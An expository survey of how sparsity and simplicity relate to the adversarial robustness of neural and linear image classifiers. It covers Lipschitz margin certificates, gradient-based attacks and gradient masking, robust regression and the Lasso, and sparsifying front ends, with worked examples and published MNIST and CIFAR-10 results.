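# Sparsity, Simplicity and the Robustness of Neural Classifiers

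## What do robustness, sparsity and simplicity mean for a classifier?

A neural classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a score for each possible class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of ordinary and robust models, reports that the best classifiers are right 99.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Yet someone who knows the network can usually find a change to the photograph that is too small for a person to notice but alters the prediction. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery of these perturbations to two papers from the early 2010s, one by Battista Biggio and co-workers and one by Christian Szegedy and co-workers. A classifier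 is robust at an input if no perturbation below a stated size changes its prediction there.

Many researchers have hoped that simple classifiers would also be robust. In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, for instance, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) started from Occam's razor and presumed a link between how sparse a classifier is and how well it resists attack. Testing that hope takes some care, because "simple" can refer to at least six different properties, and because failing to break a classifier doesn't prove that it is robust.

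### Scores, margins and perturbations

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, and gives each class k a score s_k(x). The standard model in this literature is the ReLU network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds an offset to every entry, and replaces negative entries with zero. The last layer skips the replacement, since scores may be negative. The replacement is called the ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. Each entry is the value of one neuron, and a neuron is active on a given input if that value is above zero. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the whole network acts as a single affine function, meaning one matrix multiplication plus one offset. A part of input space where this holds is called a linear region, and a ReLU network applies one affine function on each region.

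The margin at x is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive when the prediction is right.

Four measures of perturbation size are common. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any coordinate, ℓ2 is Euclidean length, ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and ℓ0 is the number of coordinates changed. A perturbation can be within the usual limit on one measure and well over it on another. On CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, which lets every colour value move by up to 8 steps out of 255. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by the full 8 steps has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5.

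A threat model specifies the norm, the size limit and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker can only query the network. All these norms are crude measures of whether a change should matter. Muthukumar objects in *From Parsimony To Local Sensitivity* that they treat all directions, inputs and tasks alike, and so cannot distinguish a harmless change from one that alters the correct label. For example, a slight shift in brightness can have the same norm as a few strokes that turn a 3 into an 8.

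Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly, both unaltered and under every allowed perturbation. Nobody can try every perturbation, so in practice it is the share that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack anyone has run, and the figure can only fall as attacks improve. The most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel took from the public leaderboard RobustBench has 75.28% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 and 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images.

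### The margin certificate

One short argument turns a margin into a guarantee. Take an input x with predicted class y, pick a rival class j, and let g(x) = s_y(x) − s_j(x). The rival can overtake only if g falls to zero. Now suppose g has Lipschitz constant K, meaning that it changes by at most K per unit of input change. Then for every perturbation δ,

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − K‖δ‖,

and the right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ < g(x)/K. Repeat this for every rival and keep the smallest quotient. If the same K serves for all of them, the prediction cannot change while the perturbation is smaller than the margin divided by K. That quotient is a certified radius.

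With a margin of 2 and a constant of 10, the radius is 0.2. A perturbation of length 0.15 can lower the margin by at most 1.5, which leaves at least 0.5. A perturbation of length 0.3 could lower it by 3, enough to flip the prediction. But the slope may be much gentler than 10 in most directions, so we can't tell from this argument whether the prediction would flip.

The theorem doesn't require g to be a neural network. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) presented the first formal guarantees of this kind for individual inputs in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states the theorem for general ℓp norms. For ℓp perturbations, the constant K is the largest ℓq length of the gradient of g, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so for an ℓ∞ attack it is the largest ℓ1 length.

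Some formulas include an extra √2 because their L is the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of scores. One score can rise while another falls, so their difference can change up to √2 times as fast as the vector. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, therefore certify a radius of margin/(√2·L), which would be 0.14 in the example if the 10 were the constant for the whole network. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) bounds each score difference directly.

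The certified radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant. Multiplying every score by ten increases both tenfold and leaves the radius unchanged. *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* (2023) makes the corresponding point about training, that a large constant is acceptable if the model separates the classes well. A large margin alone doesn't guarantee a large radius either. Brau and colleagues show an ordinary 56-layer network whose margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. On the same image, a network built to have a constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24. They also stress that a certified prediction is stable but may still be wrong.

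K is hard to calculate, but it can be bounded quickly by multiplying the constants of the layers. A weight matrix's constant is its spectral norm, the most it can stretch any vector, and a ReLU's is 1. The product is never less than K but is often much larger. On a network trained without regard to robustness, Tsuzuku and colleagues found that the bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could locate. Using the slope near each input instead increased the radius by another factor of 1.13, and the smallest perturbation their attack needed was still 1.82 times larger. Altogether, the certified radius was roughly 80 times smaller than that perturbation, so a tiny certified radius may reflect a poor bound more than a fragile network. Standard attention layers, the core of transformer models, have no finite global constant.

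### Six kinds of simplicity

- Few non-zero weights. Unstructured sparsity means that many individual weights are zero, in no required pattern, typically because someone pruned the small ones. (In a purely linear classifier this does help against ℓ∞ perturbations.)
- Few active neurons. Activation sparsity depends on the input, since different inputs switch on different neurons.
- Low rank. A weight matrix of rank r squeezes every input into r directions. Structured compressibility is the looser version, in which a few neurons, filters or singular directions hold most of a layer's weight magnitude.
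- Low intrinsic dimension. This is a property of the data. Photographs of one object under changing light have thousands of pixel coordinates but vary in only a handful of directions.
- A plain decision boundary. The boundary is the set of inputs where the top two scores tie, and it is plain if it consists of few flat pieces or bends gently.
- Few parameters, meaning a small network, whatever values its weights take. There is a serious case that robustness needs more of them.

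A classifier can easily have one of these properties without another. Guo and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, without removing any weights, and about 45% of the neurons feeding its last layer still output zero. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with 0.001 in every entry has no zeros and has rank one, while the identity matrix of the same size is 99.9% zeros and has full rank. Both have a spectral norm of 1.

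Sparsity and the Lipschitz constant come apart more dramatically. Take inputs with 1,000 coordinates and a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, which has room for more than two million weights. Set all but three to zero, so that the score difference between its two classes is

g(x) = 100 · ReLU(100 · ReLU(100 · x_1)) − 1.

This network is simple by almost any measure. At most two hidden neurons are ever active, every weight matrix has rank one, and the decision boundary is a single hyperplane at x_1 = 0.000001. The network's Lipschitz constant is 100 × 100 × 100, or one million. An input with x_1 = 0.000003 has a margin of 2, as in the earlier example, but its certified radius is now 0.000002, which here equals the true distance to the boundary.

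The same network is robust at other inputs. At x_1 = 0.5 the margin is 499,999 and the radius is just under 0.5. At x_1 = −0.5 both neurons are off, and the network predicts the other class with a margin of 1. The global constant certifies a radius of only one millionth there. But the slope is zero within distance 0.5 of that input, so a local constant certifies a radius of 0.5, the full size of the neighbourhood. Guo and colleagues state the certificate in this local form, with the radius capped at the size of the neighbourhood over which the constant holds.

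### How researchers measure robustness

An attack searches for a perturbation within the limit that makes the classifier err. The attack that needs the least computation takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compute the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input and move every coordinate by the full allowance ε in the direction that raises the loss. For logistic regression, this "fast gradient sign method" finds exactly the worst ℓ∞ perturbation. In a deep network, the gradient may change substantially along the step. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an input and its one-step adversarial example lie in different linear regions, and that the network is more non-linear along the attack direction than along a random one.

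Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and moves the point back to the nearest allowed position whenever it leaves the limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built a training method around it. Their objective is

minimise over the weights: the average over the data of [ the maximum over allowed δ of loss(x + δ) ].

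In adversarial training, PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training on the perturbed inputs handles the outer minimum. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried this with their one-step attack in place of PGD, and cut a network's error under that attack on MNIST from 89.4% to 17.9%. Because the inner search is approximate, the method doesn't guarantee robustness.

Both attacks need a usable gradient, and evaluations have most often gone wrong when they lacked one. Gradient masking occurs, sometimes by accident, when a defence makes the gradient useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. The gradient of cross-entropy, the usual training loss, shrinks to zero as the network's probability for the correct class approaches 1. Multiplying all scores by a large number leaves every prediction unchanged, but it pushes this probability so close to 1 that the computer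 rounds the gradient to zero, leaving PGD without a direction to move in. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model. Under their improved PGD, the model's accuracy was 79.67% with cross-entropy and 41.16% with a loss that rescaling does not affect.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly. One of the broken defences was stochastic activation pruning, which switches off neurons at random while the network runs. The randomness makes any single gradient unreliable, but the attack averaged gradients over many random draws and reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10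 to 0%.

They list some warning signs of gradient masking: a one-step attack beats a multi-step one, an attack without gradients beats one with them, or an attack with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fails. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, caution that a defence can pass the whole checklist and still appear robust because of masking.

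The common remedy is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled from four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically and use different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that flips the prediction, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. On 49 published models without random components, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than originally reported in all but one case, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. One MNIST defence dropped from 64.25% to zero, while the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that measured robustness is still sensitive to how one configures the attack, and that a figure from a one-step attack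 should not be treated as comparable to an AutoAttack figure.

Attacks give an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound. The two bounds are occasionally close. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network with a verified robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, and AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 93.96%. Such close bounds are rare for large networks because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

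### Universal perturbations

The attacks described so far tailor the perturbation to one input. A universal perturbation is a single vector v, within a stated size limit, that changes the prediction on most inputs when added to them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such vectors by going through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current v failed to fool the network on an image, they added the smallest extra perturbation that did, then shrank v back to the limit. With a limit of 10 on a pixel scale of about 250, one vector changed the predicted label of 93.7% of validation images for a network called VGG-F. The vectors also transfer between networks. One computed for VGG-19 fooled each of the five other tested architectures on more than half the images. These fooling rates count all changed predictions, including those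 that were wrong to begin with, so they are not quite one minus robust accuracy.

### Four grades of evidence

Some claims have been proved for every classifier of a given form. The margin certificate, for example, holds regardless of how the weights were obtained. Existence theorems are also in this category. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with one hidden layer and enough neurons can represent essentially any function, including robust ones, but that this does not establish whether training will find such a network. Software can also implement a sound theorem incorrectly. Brau and colleagues describe a certifier that, because of implementation flaws, certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius within which attacks succeeded.

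Other claims are proved for the networks that training produces, given assumptions about the data, the loss and the training method. Such claims are harder to prove, and the proofs tend to cover small networks and idealised data.

A conjecture has arguments or experiments behind it but no proof. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points on individual images and kept reaching similar loss values, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would do much better. The three-point drop under AutoAttack suggests that the conjecture has held up well for their own network. It does not extend to networks with masked gradients, where changing only the loss function can halve the measured accuracy.

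The remaining claims are measurements, and each applies only to a particular dataset, norm, perturbation limit and attack. One adversarial example within the limit proves that the classifier is not robust at that input, but a failed search does not prove that it is robust, because a better search might succeed.

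## Why can a sparse linear classifier resist small changes to every input?

A short formula gives the strongest attack on a linear classifier, without any search. The formula also shows when zero weights help. They can make a classifier much harder to fool with small changes to every pixel, but they can also make it easier to fool in other ways.

### How much margin an attack can remove

A linear classifier for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, computes g(x) = w·x + b and predicts the sign of g(x). Its margin at x is y·g(x). A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w·δ), the sum of y·w_i·δ_i over the coordinates i.

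An ℓ∞ attack of size ε can move each coordinate anywhere between −ε and ε. The worst move for coordinate i is the full ε in whichever direction lowers the margin, and it costs ε|w_i|. The coordinates don't interact, so the attack can make every worst move at once, and the total loss is exactly

ε(|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖_1.

Together, these moves are the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues.

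For an ℓ2 attack, δ has length at most ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·δ can't change the margin by more than ε‖w‖_2, and a step of length ε straight towards the boundary achieves that. In general, an ℓp attack can reduce the margin by up to ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 as before and the ℓq norm is called the "dual" of the ℓp norm. The dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, so an ℓ1 attack can reduce the margin by up to ε times the largest absolute weight.

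Dividing the margin by ‖w‖_q therefore gives the size of perturbation that the classifier tolerates. This is the earlier margin certificate, but because a linear function has the same slope everywhere, the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. With more than two classes, the same calculation applies to each competing class. Restricting pixel values to a fixed range can only weaken the attack.

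### A worked example

Suppose images have 784 pixels and the average images of the two classes are μ and −μ. Ten pixels have a signal (the value of μ at that pixel) of 0.5, and the other 774 have a signal of 0.05. The input is the average image of the positive class, and b is zero.

If the weights equal the signal, the margin is 10 × 0.25 + 774 × 0.0025 = 4.435. The ℓ1 norm of the weights is 5 + 38.7 = 43.7, so the classifier tolerates an ℓ∞ change of about 0.10. The ℓ2 norm and the ℓ2 tolerance are both 2.11.

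Setting the 774 weak weights to zero reduces the margin to 2.5 and the ℓ1 norm to 5. The ℓ∞ tolerance rises to 0.50 because the weak pixels supplied 44% of the margin but 89% of the ℓ1 norm. The ℓ2 tolerance, however, drops to 1.58.

| Weights | ℓ∞ tolerance | ℓ2 tolerance | ℓ1 tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the signal on all 784 pixels | 0.10 | **2.11** | 8.87 |
| Equal to the signal on the 10 strong pixels only | **0.50** | 1.58 | 5.00 |
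| Equal to the signal on 10 weak pixels only | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| The same on all 784 pixels | 0.06 | 1.56 | **43.70** |

The third row has as many zeros as the second but is worse than the first in every column, so sparsity helps only if the classifier keeps the strong features. As long as every weight has the same sign as its pixel's signal, the ℓ∞ tolerance is the average signal, with each pixel counted in proportion to its weight. The tolerance can therefore never exceed the strongest signal, and any weight on a weaker pixel lowers it.

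Real images scatter around their class average, which gives the weak pixels a use that the table leaves out: averaging over many of them reduces noise. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, work out the best balance when the scatter is Gaussian. Assume equally common classes and independent noise of standard deviation 1 on every pixel. The accuracy of a linear classifier under an ℓ∞ attack then depends only on the ratio

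(w·μ − ε‖w‖_1) / ‖w‖_2.

When each weight has the same sign as its pixel's signal, the numerator is the sum of |w_i|(|μ_i| − ε). If a pixel's signal is smaller than ε, any nonzero weight on it makes a negative contribution, so its best weight is zero. The best weights for the other pixels are proportional to |μ_i| − ε. Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding.

At ε = 0.1, the optimal classifier in the example uses only the ten strong pixels. It correctly classifies 94.3% of unaltered images and 89.7% of attacked ones. The classifier with weights equal to the signal correctly classifies 98.2% of unaltered images but only 51.2% of attacked ones, which is close to chance. Under an ℓ2 attack of length 1, however, it is more accurate than the sparse classifier (86.6% versus 71.9%). And if ε is only 0.04, the optimal classifier gives some weight to all 784 pixels, so the best classifier's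 sparsity depends on the strength of the attack.

### Pruning a linear classifier

Guo and colleagues looked for the same contrast between norms in trained classifiers. They define r_∞ as accuracy under the one-step ℓ∞ attack, and r_2 as the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the decision boundary, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. Their theorem for two classes assumes that the classes are equally common and that the classifier has the same accuracy t on both. Write m_+ and m_− for the average correctly classified input of each class. Then

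r_2 = (t/2) · w·(m_+ − m_−) / ‖w‖_2 and r_∞ ≤ (t/2) · w·(m_+ − m_−) / (ε‖w‖_1).

They concluded from the ℓ1 norm in the second formula that sparse weights favour ℓ∞ robustness. They saw no such link for r_2, which is largest when w points along m_+ − m_−, usually a dense direction.

The second formula gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, derived from Markov's inequality, so a larger value doesn't imply higher robust accuracy. The bound equals t times the average ℓ∞ tolerance of correctly classified inputs, divided by ε. Since r_∞ can't exceed t, the bound is uninformative whenever that average tolerance is at least ε. The dual-norm identity supports the same conclusion more firmly. The paper's version for more than two classes gives upper bounds for both measures and needs two further assumptions about how the one-step attack behaves.

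Their experiment is more persuasive. They trained ten linear classifiers to tell handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST, with an average accuracy of 99.17%. They then repeatedly set the smallest third of the remaining weights to zero and retrained, until 99.74% of the weights were zero, leaving two of 784. Accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1 rose as the classifiers became sparser, until pruning began to damage ordinary accuracy as well. The average ℓ2 distance fell from 2.0103 to 2.0009 after the first round of pruning. This 0.5% drop is small, but it is several times the variation between the ten classifiers, and a second ℓ2 attack showed a similar drop.

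Gradient masking can't explain these results, since for two classes the one-step attack is exactly the worst case. Classifiers for all ten digits showed the same pattern. (In deep networks, Guo and colleagues found that moderate pruning improved both measures.)

### Attacks that change only a few coordinates

An ℓ1 attacker is limited in the total change it can make across all inputs, and does the most damage by putting all of that change on the coordinate with the largest weight. The defender should therefore keep the largest weight small relative to the margin, which favours spreading the weights evenly. In the worked example, a classifier with equal weights tolerates an ℓ1 change of 43.7, nearly nine times as much as the ten-pixel classifier does.

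An attacker trying to get past a spam filter wants to change as few words as possible. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) trained support vector machines, which are linear classifiers that aim for a large margin, with penalties on different norms of the weights. One task was to detect spam from the presence or absence of 200 words, and another was to detect malicious PDF files from counts of 114 keywords. The attacker knew each classifier completely. Performance fell most slowly with a penalty on the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute weight. This is the dual norm for an attacker who changes few words, but penalizing it produces few zero weights. A mixture of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ penalties gave much sparser weights with reasonable security.

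An ℓ0 attack limits how many coordinates change but not how far each one moves. An unbounded change to any one coordinate with a non-zero weight can therefore flip a linear classifier's prediction, whatever its other weights are. *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) contrasts this with ℓp attacks for p ≥ 1, against which the best possible classifier for Gaussian classes is in many cases linear.

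Beliaev, Delgosha and colleagues, in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, replace the weighted sum with a truncated one. The classifier multiplies each coordinate by its weight, sorts the products, discards the k largest and the k smallest, and adds up the rest. If k pixels change enormously, their products are among those discarded. For two Gaussian classes with independent noise on each coordinate, they prove that the best truncated classifier tolerates nearly as many changed coordinates as any classifier can, in the limit of many dimensions.

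Truncation works poorly with sparse weights. On the noise-free average image, weights equal to the signal make all 784 products positive, and the truncated classifier stays correct after arbitrary changes to as many as 391 pixels. With weights on the ten strong pixels alone, it stays correct after at most four changes. A fifth change leaves five useful products, and truncation discards them all.

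### Robust regression and the Lasso

Conversely, requiring robustness to small changes in every feature can produce zero weights even when sparsity is not an explicit goal. The oldest results of this kind concern regression, which predicts a number y instead of a class. The Lasso is a regression method that minimises the squared error plus a constant times ‖w‖_1, and statisticians value it because it sets many weights exactly to zero.

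*Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) showed that this penalty is equivalent to protection against a particular adversary. The training data form a matrix X with one row per example and one column per feature. The adversary may add any vector of ℓ2 length up to c to each column, and the learner chooses w to minimise the worst-case length of the error vector y − Xw.

For fixed weights, disturbing column i by δ_i shifts the error vector by −w_iδ_i. By the triangle inequality, all the disturbances together lengthen it by at most c‖w‖_1. The adversary can achieve this by lining up every shift with the existing error. The worst case is therefore exactly

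‖y − Xw‖_2 + c‖w‖_1.

The proof requires no assumption about where the data came from. The ordinary Lasso squares the error term, but it has the same solutions as the unsquared version once the constant is adjusted.

Robustness also explains why some weights are zero. Xu and colleagues prove that a feature can receive zero weight if some allowed disturbance would make it useless. In particular, its weight must be zero if its column is within c of being perpendicular to the target and to all the features in use. The adversary can erase such a feature's contribution, so the classifier gains nothing by relying on it.

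*Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) responds to the objection that the ℓ1 penalty is an artefact of this choice of adversary by arguing that the same set of disturbances can be derived from a penalty on the number of non-zero weights. The adversary in this theorem has a budget for each feature and may use it all on a single example, whereas the usual ℓ∞ attacker in adversarial training can change every feature of every example by up to the same small amount. With n examples, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε changes a column by at most ε√n, so setting c = ε√n covers every such attack, along with many that an ℓ∞ attacker couldn't carry out.

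Xu and colleagues also prove that a sparse method can't be stable in the learning-theory sense, which requires that replacing one training example barely changes the result. The Lasso's predictions can withstand disturbed features even though its choice of features is sensitive to the training set.

### Adversarially trained regression

Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, studied the adversary that perturbs each example separately. By the dual-norm identity, an ℓ∞ attack increases the absolute error on every example by ε‖w‖_1, so adversarial training minimises the average of

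(|y_i − w·x_i| + ε‖w‖_1)².

Expanding the square gives the ordinary squared error, a term in ‖w‖_1², and a cross term 2ε|y_i − w·x_i|·‖w‖_1. The cross term makes the penalty depend on how badly the model fits, which the Lasso's doesn't. (With absolute instead of squared errors there is no cross term, and the equivalence with an ℓ1 penalty is exact.)

In practice, ℓ∞ adversarial training and the Lasso can give very similar solutions. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten measured variables, Ribeiro and colleagues found that ℓ∞ adversarial training set weights to zero, and that the weights changed with ε almost exactly as the Lasso's changed with its penalty. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, proved that the two match when the outputs are positive, the features are centred on zero, and the weights are small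 enough. For features with a symmetric distribution around zero, the match is approximate.

ℓ∞ adversarial training and the Lasso differ when there are more features than examples, so that many choices of weights fit the training data perfectly. If no example's features are a linear combination of the others', adversarial training returns the perfect fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm for every ε up to a positive threshold, whereas the Lasso only approaches that solution as its penalty shrinks to zero. The 2023 paper gives the exact threshold as 1/(n‖α‖_∞), where α maximises α·y among vectors for which no entry of Xᵀα exceeds 1 in absolute value. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, the adversarially trained model's training error dropped abruptly to zero at the threshold, while the Lasso's declined gradually.

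A single training example shows why the jump occurs. Putting weight on the largest coordinate of x moves the prediction towards y with the smallest increase in the penalty. Each unit of movement reduces the absolute error by 1 and raises the penalty by ε/‖x‖_∞. If ε is less than ‖x‖_∞, their sum keeps falling until the fit is perfect, and if ε is greater, any movement raises the sum, so the weights stay at zero. The Lasso squares the error but not the penalty, so each further step reduces the squared error by less, and the penalty stops the fit before it is perfect.

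Adversarial training also has a practical advantage over the Lasso. The standard error guarantee for the Lasso requires a penalty that grows with the noise level in y, which is usually unknown. In the corresponding guarantee of Ribeiro and colleagues for adversarial training, the required ε does not depend on the scale of the noise. The square-root Lasso, a variant, has the same property.

The type of norm still matters when the classifier fits the training data perfectly. The 2023 paper bounds the extra error an ℓ∞ attack can cause when the chosen fit has the smallest ℓ2 norm instead, and the bound includes a factor of the square root of the number of features.

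### The most robust separator

For classifiers, the link between robustness and small norms is exact whenever some linear classifier gets every training example right. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) starts from a known result in robust optimisation. A linear classifier is maximally robust if it withstands the largest possible ε on all training examples. Rescaling the weights and offset doesn't affect predictions, so we can scale them until the smallest margin in the training set is 1. The classifier then tolerates perturbations smaller than 1/‖w‖_q, so the most robust classifier is the one with the smallest dual norm, ‖w‖_q.

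Finding a maximally robust linear classifier for ℓ∞ attacks means minimising ‖w‖_1 subject to one linear constraint per training example. This is a linear program, and with n examples it always has a solution with at most n non-zero weights. With 100 training images of 784 pixels each, for example, some maximally robust classifier ignores at least 684 pixels.

Faghri and colleagues then combine this with theorems about which classifier a training method reaches when many fit the data. Gradient descent converges in direction to the classifier with the smallest ℓ2 norm, which is maximally robust to ℓ2 attacks. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, reaches the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm, which is maximally robust to ℓ∞ attacks. Sign gradient descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, is the best of the three against ℓ1 attacks.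 The combined result assumes separable data, an exponential loss, sufficiently small steps and unlimited training time, and it covers robustness only on the training examples.

Their experiments on synthetic data with more dimensions than examples agreed with the theory, and the gaps between methods widened as the number of dimensions per example grew. An ℓ1 penalty close to zero also led to the classifier most robust to ℓ∞ perturbations. Adversarial training produced this classifier only when they supplied the right ε in advance.

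The architecture can change which kind of sparsity emerges. Training a two-layer linear convolutional network with gradient descent produces a classifier whose Fourier coefficients have the smallest ℓ1 norm. These coefficients measure how heavily the classifier weights each spatial frequency. For almost all separable datasets, and under conditions on the step size and convergence, this classifier is maximally robust to perturbations that change every frequency by a small amount.

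These results explain how three rows of the earlier table could arise. Suppose the training set consists of only the two average images, μ and −μ, and all weights start at zero. Every gradient is then proportional to μ. Gradient descent produces weights proportional to the signal, with an ℓ∞ tolerance of 0.10. Coordinate descent changes only the weights on strong pixels and reaches a tolerance of 0.50. Sign gradient descent produces equal weights, with a tolerance of 0.06. All three classifiers label both images correctly, so training accuracy does not distinguish them.

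## Can sparse representations stop a perturbation inside the network?

A sparse linear classifier ignores the same pixels in every image. Other classifiers can compute many coefficients or neuron values and set most of them to zero, with the input determining which ones. A perturbation then affects the prediction only through the few nonzero values, provided it is too small to make any of the others nonzero. The proofs below all depend on this condition.

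### Keeping only the largest coefficients

An image with N pixels can be described by its N pixel values or, equally well, by N wavelet coefficients. Each coefficient multiplies a small pattern with a particular size and position, and the results add up to the image. Most natural images have a few large wavelet coefficients and many tiny ones. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) uses this property in a "sparsifying front end" for a linear classifier. The front end computes the coefficients, keeps the K largest in absolute value, sets the rest to zero and converts the result back into pixels.

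Their analysis assumes that an unaltered image has exactly K non-zero coefficients, so the front end returns it unchanged. Let M be the largest ℓ1 norm of any pattern in the basis. By the dual-norm argument, an ℓ∞ attack of size ε can change a coefficient by at most εM. A zero coefficient can therefore grow to at most εM in magnitude, and a non-zero one can shrink by at most εM. If all K non-zero coefficients are larger than 2εM in magnitude, the front end keeps the same K patterns with or without the attack.

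In that case the front end discards every part of the perturbation that lies outside the K patterns. For a linear classifier with weights w, this has the same effect as replacing w with w_K, its projection onto those patterns. The margin before the attack stays the same, but the most an attack can reduce it by changes from ε‖w‖_1 to ε‖w_K‖_1.

To estimate ‖w_K‖_1, Marzi and colleagues assume that the weights are drawn independently from one distribution with mean and median zero. An attacker who knows w but not the front end moves every pixel by ε according to the sign of its weight. They prove that the front end reduces the effect of this attack to about K/N of its original size. An attacker who also knows the front end uses w_K instead of w. The remaining effect is at most K/N times a power of log N, provided the patterns are localised, meaning that their ℓ1 norms grow no faster than log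 N.

The front end weakens an informed attack more when its patterns are localised. Suppose the image has 784 pixels, the front end keeps 16 coefficients and the weights are Gaussian. An attacker who doesn't know about the front end retains 16/784, or 1/49, of the original effect. If each pattern covers the whole image evenly, the informed attacker retains the square root of that, 1/7, because w_K still has some weight on every pixel and an ℓ∞ attacker can use them all. If each pattern were a single pixel, the informed attacker would also retain 1/49.

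The assumption of random weights is harder to accept. Training moves the weights towards patterns in the images, so a trained w is not independent of the patterns the front end keeps. If w lies entirely within those patterns, w_K equals w and the front end removes none of the attack's effect. The factor K/N is proved only for typical random classifiers, and trained ones may behave differently.

### What front ends achieved on MNIST

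Marzi and colleagues tested the front end on a support vector machine that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. They retrained the classifier on sparsified images and set ε to one eighth of the pixel range.

| Attack | Accuracy without front end | Accuracy keeping 2% of coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.20% | 98.59% |
| Attacker doesn't know about the front end | 0% | 97.31% |
| Attacker knows about the front end | 0% | 94.62% |

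Keeping 1–5% of the coefficients worked best for all pairs of digits. Keeping fewer distorts the image, and keeping more lets more of the perturbation through.

The informed attack is optimal only if the front end keeps the same patterns after the attack as before. When Marzi and colleagues kept many more coefficients, the informed attack did less damage than the uninformed one, so it was not the strongest possible attack. They noted that repeated attacks would do better there. Even at 2%, the condition on the smallest coefficient held only approximately, so 94.62% is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

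*Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018) extends the method to ReLU networks. Within one linear region, the network has a single weight vector, so the analysis above applies. A perturbation that moves the input out of the region switches some neurons on or off, which has an additional effect that the linear analysis doesn't cover.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues prove that almost no neurons switch on or off when the perturbation is small and the input has many coordinates. However, their assumptions come close to guaranteeing this result. They assume that each neuron's offset grows in proportion to the number of input coordinates, while the weighted sum of the inputs stays roughly the same size. An offset that large keeps a neuron either on or off for nearly every input, whether or not the input has been attacked.

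Their experiments used a network with two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and two ordinary layers. The front end kept 3.5% of the coefficients, and accuracy on unaltered MNIST images went from 99.31% to 98.97%. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2, the results depended heavily on the attack:

| Attack | Accuracy without front end | Accuracy with front end |
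|---|---|---|
| One-step | 42.01% | 85.35% |
| Repeated one-step | 6.34% | 74.97% |
| PGD with 100 random restarts | 5.12% | 61.04% |

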